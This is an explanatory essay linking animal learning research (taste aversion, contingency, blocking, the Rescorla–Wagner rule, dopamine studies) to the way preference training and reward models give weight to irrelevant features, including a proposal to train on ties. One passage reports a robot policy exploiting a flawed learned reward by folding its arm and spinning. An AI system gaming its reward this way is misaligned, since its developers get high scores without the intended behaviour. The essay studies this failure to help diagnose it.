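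Learning about nutrients seems to tolerate less delay than learning about poison. In pilot studies, Grove and colleagues could not produce a preference when they separated the infusion in time from the flavour.

People learn from nutrients too. In *Postingestive reward acts through behavioral reinforcement and is conserved in obesity*, 52 healthy volunteers ate flavoured yogurts, one of which contained 102 kilocalories of added maltodextrin, a carbohydrate. They later ate more of the flavour paired with maltodextrin but did not rate it as more pleasant, unlike people in evaluative conditioning experiments.

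### Aversions to innocent foods

In the laboratory experiments on aversion, researchers gave rats and mice a harmless drink before making them ill with an injection, radiation or spinning. The flavour never caused the illness, so the animals had learned a spurious correlate.

The American psychologist Ilene Bernstein showed in 1978 that medical treatment can produce the same error in people. Roitman (2022), in *Ilene Bernstein and conditioned taste aversions in humans*, describes how some young cancer patients ate Mapletoff, an unusual maple and black walnut ice cream, before chemotherapy that caused nausea or vomiting. A second group played with a toy before such treatment, and a third ate the ice cream before chemotherapy that did not upset the stomach. Weeks later, the first group tended to choose a toy over the ice cream, while the other groups ate it happily.

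When Bernstein later offered the children a choice between Mapletoff and another unusual flavour, the first group ate as much ice cream in total as the others but less Mapletoff, so a general loss of appetite does not explain the result. A single pairing had produced an aversion that was still present months later.

Knowing the true cause of an illness does not reliably prevent these aversions. Bernstein (1994), in *Development of food aversions during illness*, reports that people develop them after chemotherapy or stomach flu even when they understand that the food did not make them ill. A patient may remember eating the ice cream before treatment, so this is different from learning without noticing a pairing. Rats can acquire a taste aversion even while anaesthetised during and after drug delivery, which suggests that the learning does not depend on conscious reasoning about causes.

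Nausea may be especially effective at making people dislike the taste of a food. Bernstein describes a survey of people with food allergies. Those whose reactions included nausea came to dislike the taste of the food, while those who got hives or mouth sores avoided it but still wished they could eat it.

### Preparedness as an explanation

Explaining the rats' behaviour by preparedness is circular if the only evidence that they are prepared to connect taste with illness is that they learn the connection quickly. The experiments with newborn pups help avoid this problem by testing a prediction of the evolutionary explanation, that the bias should appear with very little experience. Domjan considers a strong genetic basis for the bias more plausible than learning before birth.

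However, preparedness alone does not explain every feature of taste aversion. The one-day-old pups learned an aversion when lithium immediately followed the taste, but not when it came 30 or 90 minutes later. Their learning was already selective, so selectivity is not enough to produce learning over long delays, although Revusky's theory might suggest that it is.

The evidence for selective association is also narrow for such a well-known finding. Of about three thousand published reports on taste aversions, Domjan estimates that fewer than a dozen include all four combinations of taste or another cue with illness or shock. His own group produced most of the controlled tests. He adds that the comparison makes little ecological sense, because avoiding poison and escaping predators are separate problems in nature. Other researchers, using different conditions, have taught rats to avoid a taste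 paired with shock, so the restriction is not absolute.

### When a restriction on causes reduces error

A selective learner behaves as if it has a prior, meaning that it expects some causes to be more likely than others before it sees any evidence. This can greatly reduce the experience it needs. Suppose a rat falls ill after meeting one poisonous food and 19 harmless sights and sounds, and that each harmless cue is present before half of its later illnesses. An unrestricted learner that keeps only the cues present every time would still have about one harmless cue left after four more illnesses. A learner that considers only flavours would identify the food after the first illness, which is a large advantage if the next dose could be fatal.

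The same restriction leads to errors when something other than food makes the learner ill. Chemotherapy and infections cause nausea, but the learner still associates it with recent flavours. It might also fail to learn that a light predicts illness, even when it does. Similarly, a reward model inherits biases from the language model it was built from, and these can help or harm depending on whether they match what makes an answer good.

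As with Skinner's pigeons, the learner's own behaviour can preserve the mistake. Someone who never again eats the dish that preceded a stomach infection cannot find out that it is harmless. Eating a food safely beforehand makes a mistaken aversion to it less likely, but it can also prevent a correct one. If someone falls ill after eating a contaminated familiar food and a harmless new one, they are likely to develop an aversion to the new one.

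A mistaken aversion matters more when there is little else to eat. Bernstein notes that healthy people with varied diets can usually choose another food. In her experiments, rats with growing tumours and no alternative food developed a strong distaste for their new diet and ate less than healthy rats. When the researchers offered them a different food, their intake nearly doubled. Changing the diet every three days also kept them eating more, because each food was replaced before the aversion to it could do as much harm.

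## Contingency and competition between cues

Linking illness mainly to flavours leaves a rat with fewer possible causes, but it may have eaten several things before falling ill. One way to choose among the remaining cues is to compare how often the outcome occurs with a cue and how often it occurs without it. The difference is a measure of contingency:

ΔP = P(outcome | cue) − P(outcome | no cue)

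ΔP is 1 if the outcome always occurs with the cue and never without it, 0 if the outcome is equally likely either way, and negative if the outcome is less likely with the cue. The table gives the expected counts for one group of rats in a fear experiment. The rats spent 60 two-minute periods with a tone and 240 without it.

| | Shock | No shock |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | 24 | 36 |
| No tone | 24 | 216 |

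The chance of a shock was 24/60 = 0.4 with the tone and 24/240 = 0.1 without it, so ΔP was 0.3. If 96 of the 240 periods without the tone had contained a shock, ΔP would have been 0, even though tone and shock would still have coincided 24 times. A learner that only counts pairings would fear the tone equally in both cases.

### Shocks with and without a tone

Rescorla (1968), in *Probability of Shock in the Presence and Absence of CS*, tested whether rats behave like that learner. The rats first learned to press a lever for food. Then, in each of five daily sessions, they heard 12 two-minute tones and received brief shocks to the feet. Rescorla later measured their fear by how much the tone alone reduced their pressing.

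The first experiment had three groups of eight rats. One group received 12 shocks per session at random times, and about 2.4 of these fell during tones. A second group had the same schedule, except Rescorla left out every shock that would have fallen outside a tone. Only the second group came to fear the tone, although both groups received the same average number of shocks during tones. The third group received 2.4 shocks per session at random times and showed no fear of the tone, so the second group's smaller total number of shocks does not explain its fear.

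The second experiment used 80 rats in ten groups to test intermediate cases. When the chance of shock during the tone was 0.4, fear of the tone was strongest if no shocks came at other times. It weakened as the chance of shock outside the tone rose to 0.1 and 0.2, and was slight or absent at 0.4. Rats with a 0.1 chance of shock during the tone and none outside it showed much more fear than rats with a 0.4 chance throughout, although they had only about 6 pairings of tone and shock instead of 24.

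Rescorla considered the possibility that shocks outside the tone simply draw attention to other things. This could explain why a cue fails to produce fear, but not why it can reduce fear. In his earlier experiment with dogs, a cue that came with fewer shocks than usual made them less fearful.

### Blocking

ΔP compares the probability of an outcome with and without a cue, but another cue may already predict that outcome. *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning* (Kamin, 1967) describes experiments on this case in rats, using a noise, a light and a shock. Kamin measured fear with a suppression ratio, which is 0.5 if the light has no effect on lever pressing and 0 if the rats stop pressing completely.

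| First phase | Second phase | Median ratio to the light |
|---|---|---|
| 16 shocks with noise | 8 shocks with noise and light | 0.45 |
| None | 8 shocks with noise and light | 0.05 |
| 24 shocks with noise | None | 0.44 |
| 8 shocks with noise and light | 16 shocks with noise | 0.25 |

The light preceded eight shocks in each of the top two groups, but only the rats without earlier noise training learned to fear it strongly. The others responded to the light much like rats that had never experienced it with a shock. Psychologists call this effect blocking. It is a form of cue competition, in which one cue weakens learning about other cues presented with it.

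Kamin first suspected that rats trained with the noise failed to notice the light. But when he added the light, 106 of 153 such rats showed less fear than on the previous trial, before anything had followed the new combination. Rats could also learn quickly about the light if it brought new information. In one group, shock no longer followed the noise and light together, and a single such trial made the rats markedly less afraid of the combination. Kamin therefore considered whether rats notice a redundant cue but learn little about it because the shock no longer surprises them.

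### The Rescorla–Wagner rule

Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned surprise into an equation in 1972. On each trial, every cue that is present changes in value by

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

V is the cue's value, or associative strength. λ is the value the outcome can support, usually set to 1 when it occurs and 0 when it does not. ΣV is the total value of all cues present, so λ − ΣV is the prediction error. The learning rates α and β depend on the cue and the outcome, respectively. Absent cues contribute nothing to ΣV in Navarro's *RW1972*, a mathematical description of the rule.

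Suppose αβ = 0.3 for both of Kamin's cues. The noise's value starts at 0, and each of its first 16 pairings with shock removes 30% of the remaining error. Its value rises to 0.3, then 0.51, then 0.657, and finally 0.997 after the sixteenth trial. When the light joins the noise, the error is only 0.003, so the light can gain almost nothing. If both cues start at 0 instead, they gain value together, and after eight trials each has a value of about 0.5.

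Kamin's other results fit the same calculation. After only two noise trials, the noise would reach 0.51 and the light could still gain about 0.245. Kamin found partial blocking when he stopped the noise training early. Blocking disappeared when he extinguished fear of the noise before adding the light, because the shock was surprising again. Extinguishing fear of the noise afterwards did not restore fear of the light, as the rule predicts, because the value of an absent cue does not change.

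Blocking can reduce spurious learning, but it can also preserve it. If an animal learns to fear a harmless noise and then always meets the real cause together with that noise, it will keep fearing the noise and learn little about the real cause, because it learned about the noise first.

### The background as a competing cue

An experimental chamber has its own sights and smells, which are present on every trial. The Rescorla–Wagner rule treats this background as another cue, so the rule is sensitive to contingency even though it doesn't calculate ΔP directly.

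For the rats in the first table, only the background can predict shock between tones, so its average value settles at 0.1. During tones, the background and tone together must predict shock with a probability of 0.4, so their values sum to 0.4. This leaves 0.3 for the tone, which equals ΔP. If shocks are equally likely at all times, the background fully predicts them and the tone ends with a value of 0. If shocks are less likely during the tone, its value becomes negative, which matches the reduced fear in Rescorla's dogs.

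The tone's associative strength matches ΔP exactly only if the learning rate β is the same for shocks and for their absence. If β were twice as large for shocks, the strength would settle at about 0.39 instead of 0.3, but it would still settle at 0 when shocks were equally likely with and without the tone.

Danks (2003), in *Equilibria of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, analyses where the rule settles in general. With equal values of β, the values V stop changing on average when, for each cue, the prediction error averages zero over the trials on which that cue is present. These values are a least-squares fit, because they minimise the average of (λ − ΣV)². Ghirlanda (2018), in *Studying associative learning without solving learning equations*, shows how to calculate such values directly, including the effect of the background.

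A least-squares fit removes credit from a spurious correlate only if the learner can also detect the feature that earns the reward and the two don't always occur together. In the earlier example of 100 answers, a least-squares learner that can detect both correctness and numbered lists gives correctness a value of 1 and numbering a value of 0. If it can't detect correctness, it gives numbering a value of 0.8. If two cues always occur together, the data don't determine how to divide the credit, as with preference pairs, and the result depends on the cues' starting values and how quickly each gains value.

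The order of events also matters until learning converges. The first and last groups in Kamin's table had the same 24 trials in a different order, so a fit to all the trials at once would give the light no value in either group. But the Rescorla–Wagner rule leaves the light at about 0.5 if the noise-only trials come last. The rats that received those trials last feared the light more, with a suppression ratio of 0.25 rather than 0.45. A learner that updates after every event can therefore keep an error that fitting all the events together would correct.

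### Why frequent outcomes create an illusion of control

People often see a causal link when an outcome is frequent, even if ΔP is 0. In 1979, Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson asked students to judge how much control a button gave them over a green light. When the light came on 75% of the time whether or not they pressed, students who were not depressed overestimated their control. They were more accurate when the light came on 25% of the time. Helena Matute and her colleagues have found that people also tend to judge that a fictitious medicine works if most patients recover with or without it.

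Someone who gives a medicine to most patients will see many recoveries after treatment but have few untreated patients to compare them with. Similarly, Skinner's pigeons repeated an action so often that they had few chances to see whether food would come without it.

*The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model* (Siegel and Allan, 1996) lists judgements of correlation among the rule's applications. The illusion may arise because people stop learning too early. Suppose a cue is present on half of all trials, the outcome occurs on 80% of trials whether or not the cue is present, and αβ = 0.1 for both the cue and the background. The cue's average value rises to a peak of about 0.22 after 16 trials, because the background has not yet gained enough value to predict the outcome. By 100 trials, the cue's value has fallen to about 0.05. If the outcome occurs on only 20% of trials, the peak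 is about 0.06.

This explanation predicts that the illusion will fade with more trials. If it does not, people may be giving too much weight to trials where cue and outcome coincide, or judging something other than what ΔP measures. Deciding whether a medicine works also involves beliefs about medicine, which the equation leaves out.

### Fifteen failures to find blocking

Kamin called blocking robust and easy to reproduce. Almost fifty years later, *The elusive nature of the blocking effect* (Maes, Boddez and colleagues, 2016) reported that 15 experiments in mice and rats failed to find it. Kamin's main comparison group had no training before the noise and light appeared together. Maes and colleagues gave their control animals as many earlier shocks or food rewards as the blocking group, but paired them with a different cue.

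The last experiment closely followed a published study that had found blocking. The researchers registered their plan in advance and used 60 rats, which gave them an estimated chance of over 90% of detecting an effect as large as the original. Rats in the blocking group received 150 pairings of a sound with food, then 50 pairings of the same sound and a light with food. They responded to the light no less than the control rats did.

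None of the 15 experiments produced a statistically significant effect. Under the researchers' assumptions about the likely size of a blocking effect, the combined results were about eight times more probable if there was no blocking than if there was. Maes and colleagues argued that whether blocking occurs depends on conditions researchers do not fully understand, and that the published record may make it look more reliable than it is.

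Soto replied in *Contemporary associative learning theory predicts failures to obtain blocking* that most of the failures were unsurprising. Ten of the experiments combined cues from the same sense, such as two sounds. Animals may treat similar cues as a single whole, and learning about one cue would then not carry over to the combination in the way the Rescorla–Wagner rule assumes. In three other experiments, even the control animals barely responded to the test cue, so blocking could have reduced the response only slightly.

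That left two experiments in mice in which a light was meant to block a tone. Soto suggested that the tone may have been much more noticeable than the light. He also cited *The effect of the amount of blocking cue training on blocking* (Sanderson, Jones and Austen, 2016), in which a visual cue blocked a sound in mice only after training had continued well past the point at which they had learned to respond to the visual cue.

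The original researchers, Maes, Krypotos and colleagues, replied in *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative* that many studies have found blocking with cues from the same sense. The models Soto cited allow for weaker blocking when cues are similar, but they predict no blocking only if animals go to the extreme of treating the combined cues as a single whole. Two of the three models also predict weak responses to the test cue, but most of the experiments found strong ones.

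Small sample size is a less convincing explanation for so many failures. For each experiment with cues from the same sense, the researchers estimated at least a 70% chance of detecting the effect. If those estimates were right and the experiments were independent, the chance of ten failures in a row would be at most about six in a million. But the estimates came from published effects, which may be too large if journals favour positive results.

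Soto's explanation still needs a direct test. He knew of no experiment that had tested it by comparing blocking between cues from the same sense with blocking between cues from different senses. A large preregistered study could vary this one factor while keeping the cues equally noticeable.

Soto points out that cue competition also has support from findings outside this dispute, including Rescorla's contingency experiments and overexpectation, an effect that models of this kind predicted in advance. If two cues each have a value of 1 after separate training, together they predict an outcome of 2. When the usual outcome of 1 arrives, the error is −1, so both cues lose value even though the animal receives the same reward as before. However, other forms of competition are not universal either. Schmidt and De Houwer (2019) note that overshadowing, in which one cue weakens learning about another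 presented with it, diminishes with extended training and when the contingency is weak.

### Dopamine and blocked cues

If dopamine carries the prediction error, an artificial burst of it should allow an animal to learn about a cue that would otherwise be blocked. Elizabeth Steinberg and her colleagues tested this in 2013 with optogenetics, a method that uses light to control genetically modified neurons. They taught rats that one cue predicted sucrose, then presented a second cue together with the first. When the researchers stimulated dopamine neurons as the sucrose arrived, the rats later responded more to the second cue than control rats stimulated at other times.

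This is strong evidence that dopamine can cause learning, but the second cue itself may not have gained value. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports three experiments in which researchers stimulated dopamine neurons while rats learned about cues with and without rewards. The rats associated the cues with the events that followed, but the cues did not gain value from the stimulation. In the 2013 experiment, dopamine might therefore have taught the rats that the second cue led to sucrose, without adding value directly to the cue.

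### Looking back from a reward

The Rescorla–Wagner rule treats learning as a series of trials, and ΔP requires dividing time into periods. *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* instead defines contingency by how often rewards or shocks come per unit of time, so the measure doesn't depend on how an experimenter divides up the time between tones. In the first table, shocks came at 0.2 per minute during the tone and 0.08 per minute overall, a ratio of 2.5. If shocks were equally likely at all times, the ratio would be 1.

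In 2022, Huijeong Jeong and colleagues proposed a larger change with a model called ANCCR, in which an animal looks back when a reward arrives and learns how often a cue came before it. In this model, the dopamine response to the cue reflects this learned causal association instead of a reward prediction error.

The calculation also works for shocks. In the first table, 24 of the 48 shocks, or 50%, came during a tone, although the tone was on for only 20% of the time. With 96 shocks outside the tone, the figure would fall to 24 of 120, or 20%, exactly what chance would produce. The animal can turn the backward estimate into a prediction with Bayes' rule:

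P(outcome | cue) = P(cue | outcome) × P(outcome) / P(cue)

For the first table, this gives 0.5 × 0.16 / 0.2 = 0.4.

Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, tested what the model implies about the speed of learning. Thirsty mice heard a short tone before each drop of sugar water. Among the mice that learned, those with about a minute between trials needed an average of 94 trials, while those with ten minutes between trials needed 8.8. Both groups took about the same total time to learn. Dopamine responses to the tone also appeared after about a tenth as many trials in the ten-minute group.

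ANCCR predicts this because it updates the backward estimate only when a reward arrives. For the estimate to cover the past hour, each reward must change it ten times as much if there were six rewards in that hour than if there were sixty. The pattern held for intervals from 30 seconds to ten minutes. With an hour between trials, mice still learned quickly, but needed 3.6 trials instead of the predicted 1.3.

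Burke and colleagues tested whether longer gaps speed up learning by giving the background more time to lose value. They gave other mice six closely spaced trials a day and then left them in the apparatus for about 55 minutes without rewards. These mice still learned slowly. Mice with widely spaced trials learned faster than the closely spaced group even when they got free drops of chocolate milk between trials, so the time between rewards of the same kind seems to matter more than the overall rate of reward.

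Slow learning from closely spaced trials does not show on its own that animals learn backwards, from rewards to the cues that preceded them. The main alternative is temporal-difference learning, which updates predictions from moment to moment. Dayan and Long noted in 1997 that temporal-difference learning adds together the predictions of several cues, as the Rescorla–Wagner rule does. A version of it with the learning rate adjusted to the time between rewards came closer to the mice's behaviour, although ANCCR, the backward-learning model, still fitted better. Burke and colleagues belong to the group that developed ANCCR, so an obvious next step is for independent laboratories to repeat their experiment.

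### Extra rewards with and without another cue

Qian, Burrell and colleagues argued that temporal-difference learning can explain contingency effects if it has a suitable representation of the time between trials. In their experiments, one odour signalled a reward to mice, and the researchers then gave the mice extra rewards. When the extra rewards came without warning, the mice licked less in response to the original odour, and their dopamine response to it fell. When a second odour signalled the extra rewards, neither response changed.

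Unannounced rewards and rewards signalled by a second odour both reduce the original odour's ΔP, so ΔP alone does not explain why their effects differ. Cue competition explains this because unannounced rewards add value to the background, which is also present during the original odour, while signalled rewards add value to the second odour instead. Qian and colleagues also found that ANCCR did not predict their results.

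The developers of ANCCR responded with evidence about memory in a preprint, *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026). They trained mice with two tones, A and B, each followed by sucrose half the time. One group then heard only tone A, without sucrose, until they stopped licking. For another group, the researchers mixed in trials of tone B that still led to sucrose. When sucrose followed tone A again, the first group relearned the association within a few trials. The second group took about as long as it had the first time, and 40% of those mice never relearned it.

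On the retrospective account, an animal updates its memory of what preceded sucrose only when sucrose arrives. Presenting tone A without sucrose therefore leaves the memory that A preceded sucrose unchanged, but a reward after tone B weakens it. When the researchers suppressed dopamine neurons during the rewards after tone B, the mice later relearned tone A quickly, as the account predicts.

Temporal-difference models can explain some of this if animals infer a new hidden situation when rewards stop and store separate predictions for it. Jeong and colleagues tested this idea by presenting tone A alone for five days before starting to reward tone B in later sessions. By then, a mouse that had inferred a new situation should have protected its old memory of tone A, but relearning was still slow. This is hard to explain with hidden-situation models or with the basic Rescorla–Wagner rule, in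 which rewards after tone B cannot change the value of tone A when it is absent.

Qian and colleagues measured responses to a cue that still led to reward, while Jeong and colleagues measured how quickly mice relearned a cue after its rewards had stopped. An experiment that combined the two measurements would be more decisive. Two groups of mice would continue to receive rewards after tone A, and one group would also receive extra rewards after tone B. Both groups would then hear tone A without rewards until they stopped licking, and relearn it when the rewards returned. If the extra rewards left licking to tone A unchanged at first but slowed relearning, this would support a backward-looking memory that current behaviour does not reveal. If both groups relearned equally quickly, a forward-looking prediction error would be enough to explain the result.

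## How preference training gives weight to irrelevant features

In Rescorla's experiments, animals associated the shock with the background rather than with a tone that did not change the chance of a shock. Features also compete in preference training, and Moya and colleagues derived an equation for the resulting weights. They conclude that training will usually leave some weight on irrelevant features, even with unlimited data. However, their equation also implies that this weight disappears when quality alone determines the labels and the model can measure quality accurately.

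### Where training settles

The analysis describes each response by a list of features, such as accuracy and length, and scores it with their weighted sum. For each preference pair, Δφ is the chosen response's features minus the rejected one's. If the chosen response is two units more accurate and one unit shorter, Δφ is (2, −1). The vector θ is the change in the weights since training began. The model gives the label a probability of σ(β θ·Δφ), where θ·Δφ is the sum of each feature difference times the change in its weight.

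Here β is a DPO setting that controls how closely the policy stays to its starting model. It is unrelated to the learning rate β in the Rescorla–Wagner rule. An ordinary reward model with a linear score corresponds to β = 1 and starting weights of zero, so the same analysis covers both methods.

Each pair pushes the weights in the direction Δφ, with a strength proportional to the prediction error, 1 − σ(β θ·Δφ). Early in training the scores are close together, and σ(z) is approximately 1/2 + z/4. The error in this approximation is below 0.02 as long as z is between −1 and 1. The average push is then proportional to

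½μ − (β/4)Σθ

μ is the average of Δφ, so it shows how much more of each feature the chosen responses have. Σ is a matrix of second moments, which holds the average product of every two feature differences. The weights stop changing on average when the push is zero:

Σθ = (2/β)μ

With one quality feature, c, and one irrelevant feature, s, this becomes two equations:

Σcc θc + Σcs θs = (2/β)μc

Σcs θc + Σss θs = (2/β)μs

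Solving them gives the irrelevant weight:

θs = (2/β) × (Σcc μs − Σcs μc) / (Σcc Σss − Σcs²)

### Mean bias and correlation leakage

Moya and colleagues identify two ways preference training can give weight to an irrelevant feature. In mean bias, the chosen responses have more or less of the feature on average than the rejected ones, so μs is not zero. In correlation leakage, differences in the feature correlate with differences in quality, so Σcs is not zero. Their theorem states that if either condition holds, and no feature is an exact combination of the others, then the feature's learned weight, θs, is "generically" not zero.

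Suppose better answers tend to be longer, but chosen and rejected answers have the same average length. Then Σcs is positive and μs = 0, so leakage alone makes the formula give length a negative weight. This makes sense if the model measures quality well, because annotators must then have preferred the shorter of two equally good answers.

The next table shows how the routes combine when β = 1, Σss = 1, Σcs = 0.4 and μc = 0.5.

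| | Σcc | μs | Quality weight θc | Irrelevant weight θs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality fully explains the difference in s | 1 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Annotators also like s | 1 | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.24 |
| The model sees quality through noise | 2 | 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.22 |

In the top row, s rises by 0.4 units on average for each unit of quality. The chosen responses are 0.5 higher in quality, which explains why they are also 0.2 higher in s. Mean bias adds about 0.48 to the weight on the irrelevant feature and leakage subtracts 0.48, so the two cancel.

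If annotators also like s, the chosen responses have a lead of 0.3, and quality explains only 0.2 of it. The model gives s some weight to account for the rest. In the bottom row, annotators care only about quality, but the model has only a noisy measurement of quality. The noise doubles Σcc without changing the other averages. The irrelevant feature adds information about quality that the noisy measurement misses, so giving it some weight improves the model's predictions as long as the correlation lasts.

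### When the irrelevant weight disappears

"Generically" here means that if μ and Σ were drawn at random, the two routes would almost never cancel exactly. But in preference data, μ and Σ are related because of how annotators choose.

Suppose a judge sees two responses in random order, with feature difference D, and prefers the first with probability σ(θ†·D), where the true weights θ† are zero for every irrelevant feature. When score differences are small, μ is approximately ½Σθ†. Substituting this into the equation gives θ = θ†/β, so the irrelevant features get zero weight however strongly they correlate with quality. The same result holds without the approximation, because under the full logistic loss these weights reproduce the judge's probability for every pair, and no other weights can do better on average.

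Moya and colleagues assume this kind of judge in their formal model, because their invariance assumption makes the true spurious weights zero. The weight on an irrelevant feature then normally cancels out. For it to last, there must be another cause, such as annotators who like the feature, noisy or missing measurements of quality, or a model that cannot represent how quality affects preferences.

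Random labelling mistakes alone do not give weight to an irrelevant feature. If judges press the wrong button 20% of the time regardless of the responses, every entry in μ shrinks by 40%. In the top row of the table, the quality weight falls to 0.6 and the irrelevant weight stays at 0.

An irrelevant feature can still gain weight temporarily. The first training step moves the weights in the direction of μ, before the weight on quality is large enough to account for the preferences. With the numbers in the top row and small training steps, θs rises to about 0.15 by the time θc reaches 0.62, then gradually returns to 0. A developer who stops training early could therefore keep weight on an irrelevant feature that longer training would remove.

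The experiments in the paper created labels in several ways, which helps explain their results.

| Experiment | What determined the labels | Likely source of irrelevant weight |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, averages set directly | No simulated judge | A mean difference that quality does not explain |
| Linear model, quality-only judge | Relevant features | Early training and chance |
| Linear model, judge with other tastes | Relevant and irrelevant features | The judge's tastes |
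| Neural network | A hidden quality variable | Noisy measurements of quality |
| Hotel choices | Price, distance, rating and some amenities | Difficulty working out quality from the text |

With the quality-only judge, the irrelevant weights first overshot and then drifted down, as one would expect if they were temporary. They were still above the paper's predictions after 15,000 steps. Moya and colleagues attribute the gap to score differences that had grown too large for their approximation to hold.

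In the neural network experiment, the quality features combined a hidden quality variable with noise of about the same size. A shortcut feature followed that variable much more precisely, so the network could predict the labels well by relying on it. In the hotel task, the labels always favoured the better hotel, but the language model had to combine several facts to identify it. Attributes such as building age and lobby size tracked the answer almost perfectly.

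One linear experiment is harder to explain. The labels depended only on relevant features, yet when the researchers reversed the correlation between relevant and irrelevant features, accuracy stayed just below chance, even with up to 50,000 training pairs. The experiment limited the overall size of the weights, which can spread weight across correlated features, but it is not clear that this would produce such a large effect.

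### The same equation in the Rescorla–Wagner rule

Write x for the cues present on a trial and V for their values. The Rescorla–Wagner rule stops changing V on average when

E[x xᵀ]V = E[λx]

The left side multiplies a matrix of second moments by the learned values, as Σθ does in preference training. The right side is the average of the cues multiplied by the outcome. Near the start of training, one preference pair changes the weights in proportion to

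(2/β − θ·Δφ)Δφ

This is the Rescorla–Wagner rule with feature differences as the cues and an outcome that always equals 2/β. Both equations give a least-squares fit, so weight can shift from length to quality only if the learner can detect quality. The temporary weight on an irrelevant feature also resembles the temporary value a cue gains when an outcome is equally frequent with and without it.

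If two features always change together, neither rule has a unique solution. Moya and colleagues study reward models with a five-item example that has this problem. In their sampled comparisons, the irrelevant feature changes only when one relevant feature changes by the same amount. Training that starts with both weights at zero therefore gives the two features equal weight, even though annotators care about only one. The theorem doesn't cover this example because it assumes that the data distinguish the features.

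The match with the Rescorla–Wagner rule weakens as the scores of the two responses move apart. In overexpectation, cues lose value because together they predict too large an outcome. This has no direct counterpart for a correctly predicted pair in preference training, because the full logistic error for the chosen response is always positive, however large its lead. Such a pair can have almost no effect on the weights, but it never pushes them back.

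### Why more data of the same kind does not help

More data removes chance correlations. But if the annotators like s, the true μs in the example is 0.3, and more pairs only bring θs closer to 0.24. In a summary for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Moya and colleagues argue that fixing the problem requires changing the structure of the feedback.

How much this weight harms the model's judgments depends on how the correlation changes after training. In the example, the model gives chosen responses an average lead of 0.52. If the lead in s reverses from 0.3 to −0.3 in deployment and the lead in quality stays the same, the average lead falls to 0.38. Moya and colleagues distinguish the loss caused by such a change from ordinary estimation error. More training data of the same kind cannot remove that loss, but it does reduce estimation error, roughly in proportion to the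 inverse square root of the number of pairs.

When the researchers reversed the correlation, their neural network's accuracy was about 25%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. It stayed near that level as they increased the training set from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

Tien and colleagues showed in 2022 that a large dataset and high test accuracy do not guarantee a good reward model. They used three simulated tasks in which a robot arm reached for a target, fed a person or scratched an itch. To make the training data, they added different amounts of noise to a skilled policy and used the true reward to label which attempts were better. They trained neural reward models on 52,326 preferences, then trained new policies on the learned rewards.

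| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the reaching task, the policy folded its arm and spun. The learned reward gave this behaviour an average score of about 45, but gave the policy trained on the true reward only 3.4. The reinforcement-learning algorithm had therefore found behaviour that scored well, and the fault was in the reward model.

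The true reward in this task depended on the distance to the target and the size of the robot's movements. The reward model also received irrelevant information about joint angles and speeds. Removing these distractors greatly improved the policy, and performance fell almost steadily as the researchers left more of them in. The distractors changed accuracy on the preference test only slightly, so anyone relying on that test would have had little warning that the policy would be worse.

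The feeding task shows that a reward model can learn the wrong objective from training data that covers too few situations, even when it can observe everything relevant. In almost all the training attempts, the spoon approached the person's mouth from the front. The model learned to reward reducing the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, instead of the distance between them. This worked in front of the face, but it also rewarded moving the spoon behind the head. A few comparisons with the spoon behind the head might have corrected the mistake, but more attempts from the front would not have.

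Tien and colleagues also studied failures caused by missing information about the situation. This matches the noisy-quality case above, because other features can stand in for the missing information. Label noise probably works differently. In the linear analysis, random label noise puts no lasting weight on irrelevant features, but with limited data it makes real causes harder to distinguish from coincidences.

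### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues propose adding ties to the training data, meaning pairs of responses that are equally good but differ in irrelevant features. They pick the "winner" at random and leave the training method unchanged. Ideally, the quality difference in each tie is zero and the irrelevant difference is δ. Averaged over the two possible labels, the pair changes the irrelevant weights in proportion to

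(0 − θs·δ)δ

This is the Rescorla–Wagner update for a cue presented alone with an outcome of 0, because content that is the same in both answers cancels out of the comparison. In effect, tie training mixes extinction trials for the irrelevant feature in with the ordinary pairs.

Suppose a quarter of the training data are ties, and the second moment of the irrelevant difference is 5 in the ties and 1 in the ordinary pairs. In the example where annotators like s, the irrelevant weight then falls from 0.24 to 0.08 and the quality weight rises from 0.90 to 0.97. Ties like these always reduce the irrelevant weight when there is only one irrelevant feature. With several such features, the proof also requires assuming that adding ties does not strengthen the overall push towards them.

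The reductions in the linear experiments closely matched the predictions. Ties also worked when the responses differed slightly in quality, as long as they differed much more in irrelevant features. Making ties a quarter of the data raised the neural network's accuracy under the reversed correlation from about 25% to 70%.

For the hotel task, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, on 5,000 ordinary pairs. They then compared two ways of adding ties, each making up 30% of the combined data. In the first, the irrelevant attributes followed the hotels' small differences in quality. In the second, one randomly chosen hotel in each pair received the best irrelevant attributes and the other received the worst.

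| Training data | Accuracy with the training correlation | With no correlation | With the correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| Ties with usual attributes | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| Ties with opposite extremes | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The two kinds of ties added the same amount of data, so the amount alone does not explain the 10-point difference under the reversed correlation. The ties probably reduced the model's reliance on the irrelevant attributes without removing it, since a model that ignored them should perform about equally well in all three tests. In a separate test that varied the proportion of ties, accuracy under the reversed correlation rose from 64.1% without ties to 86.4% when ties made up half the data. About half of that gain came from the first 10% of ties.

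Tie training may help only by weakening the misleading correlation in the dataset, but developers can do this without identifying every irrelevant feature. If equally good responses differ in tone, random labels will reduce the weight on tone even if nobody has thought to measure it.

Finding equally good responses is a more serious difficulty, especially if judges confuse good answers with ones that look good. In the example where annotators like s, one unit of s adds as much to the learned score as about 0.26 units of quality. A judge with the same taste would call two answers equal if one had an extra unit of s but 0.26 fewer units of quality. The model already gives those answers equal scores, so training on them would change nothing. A more careful judge could help correct a quick judge's biases, but the ties would still preserve any bias the two judges shared.

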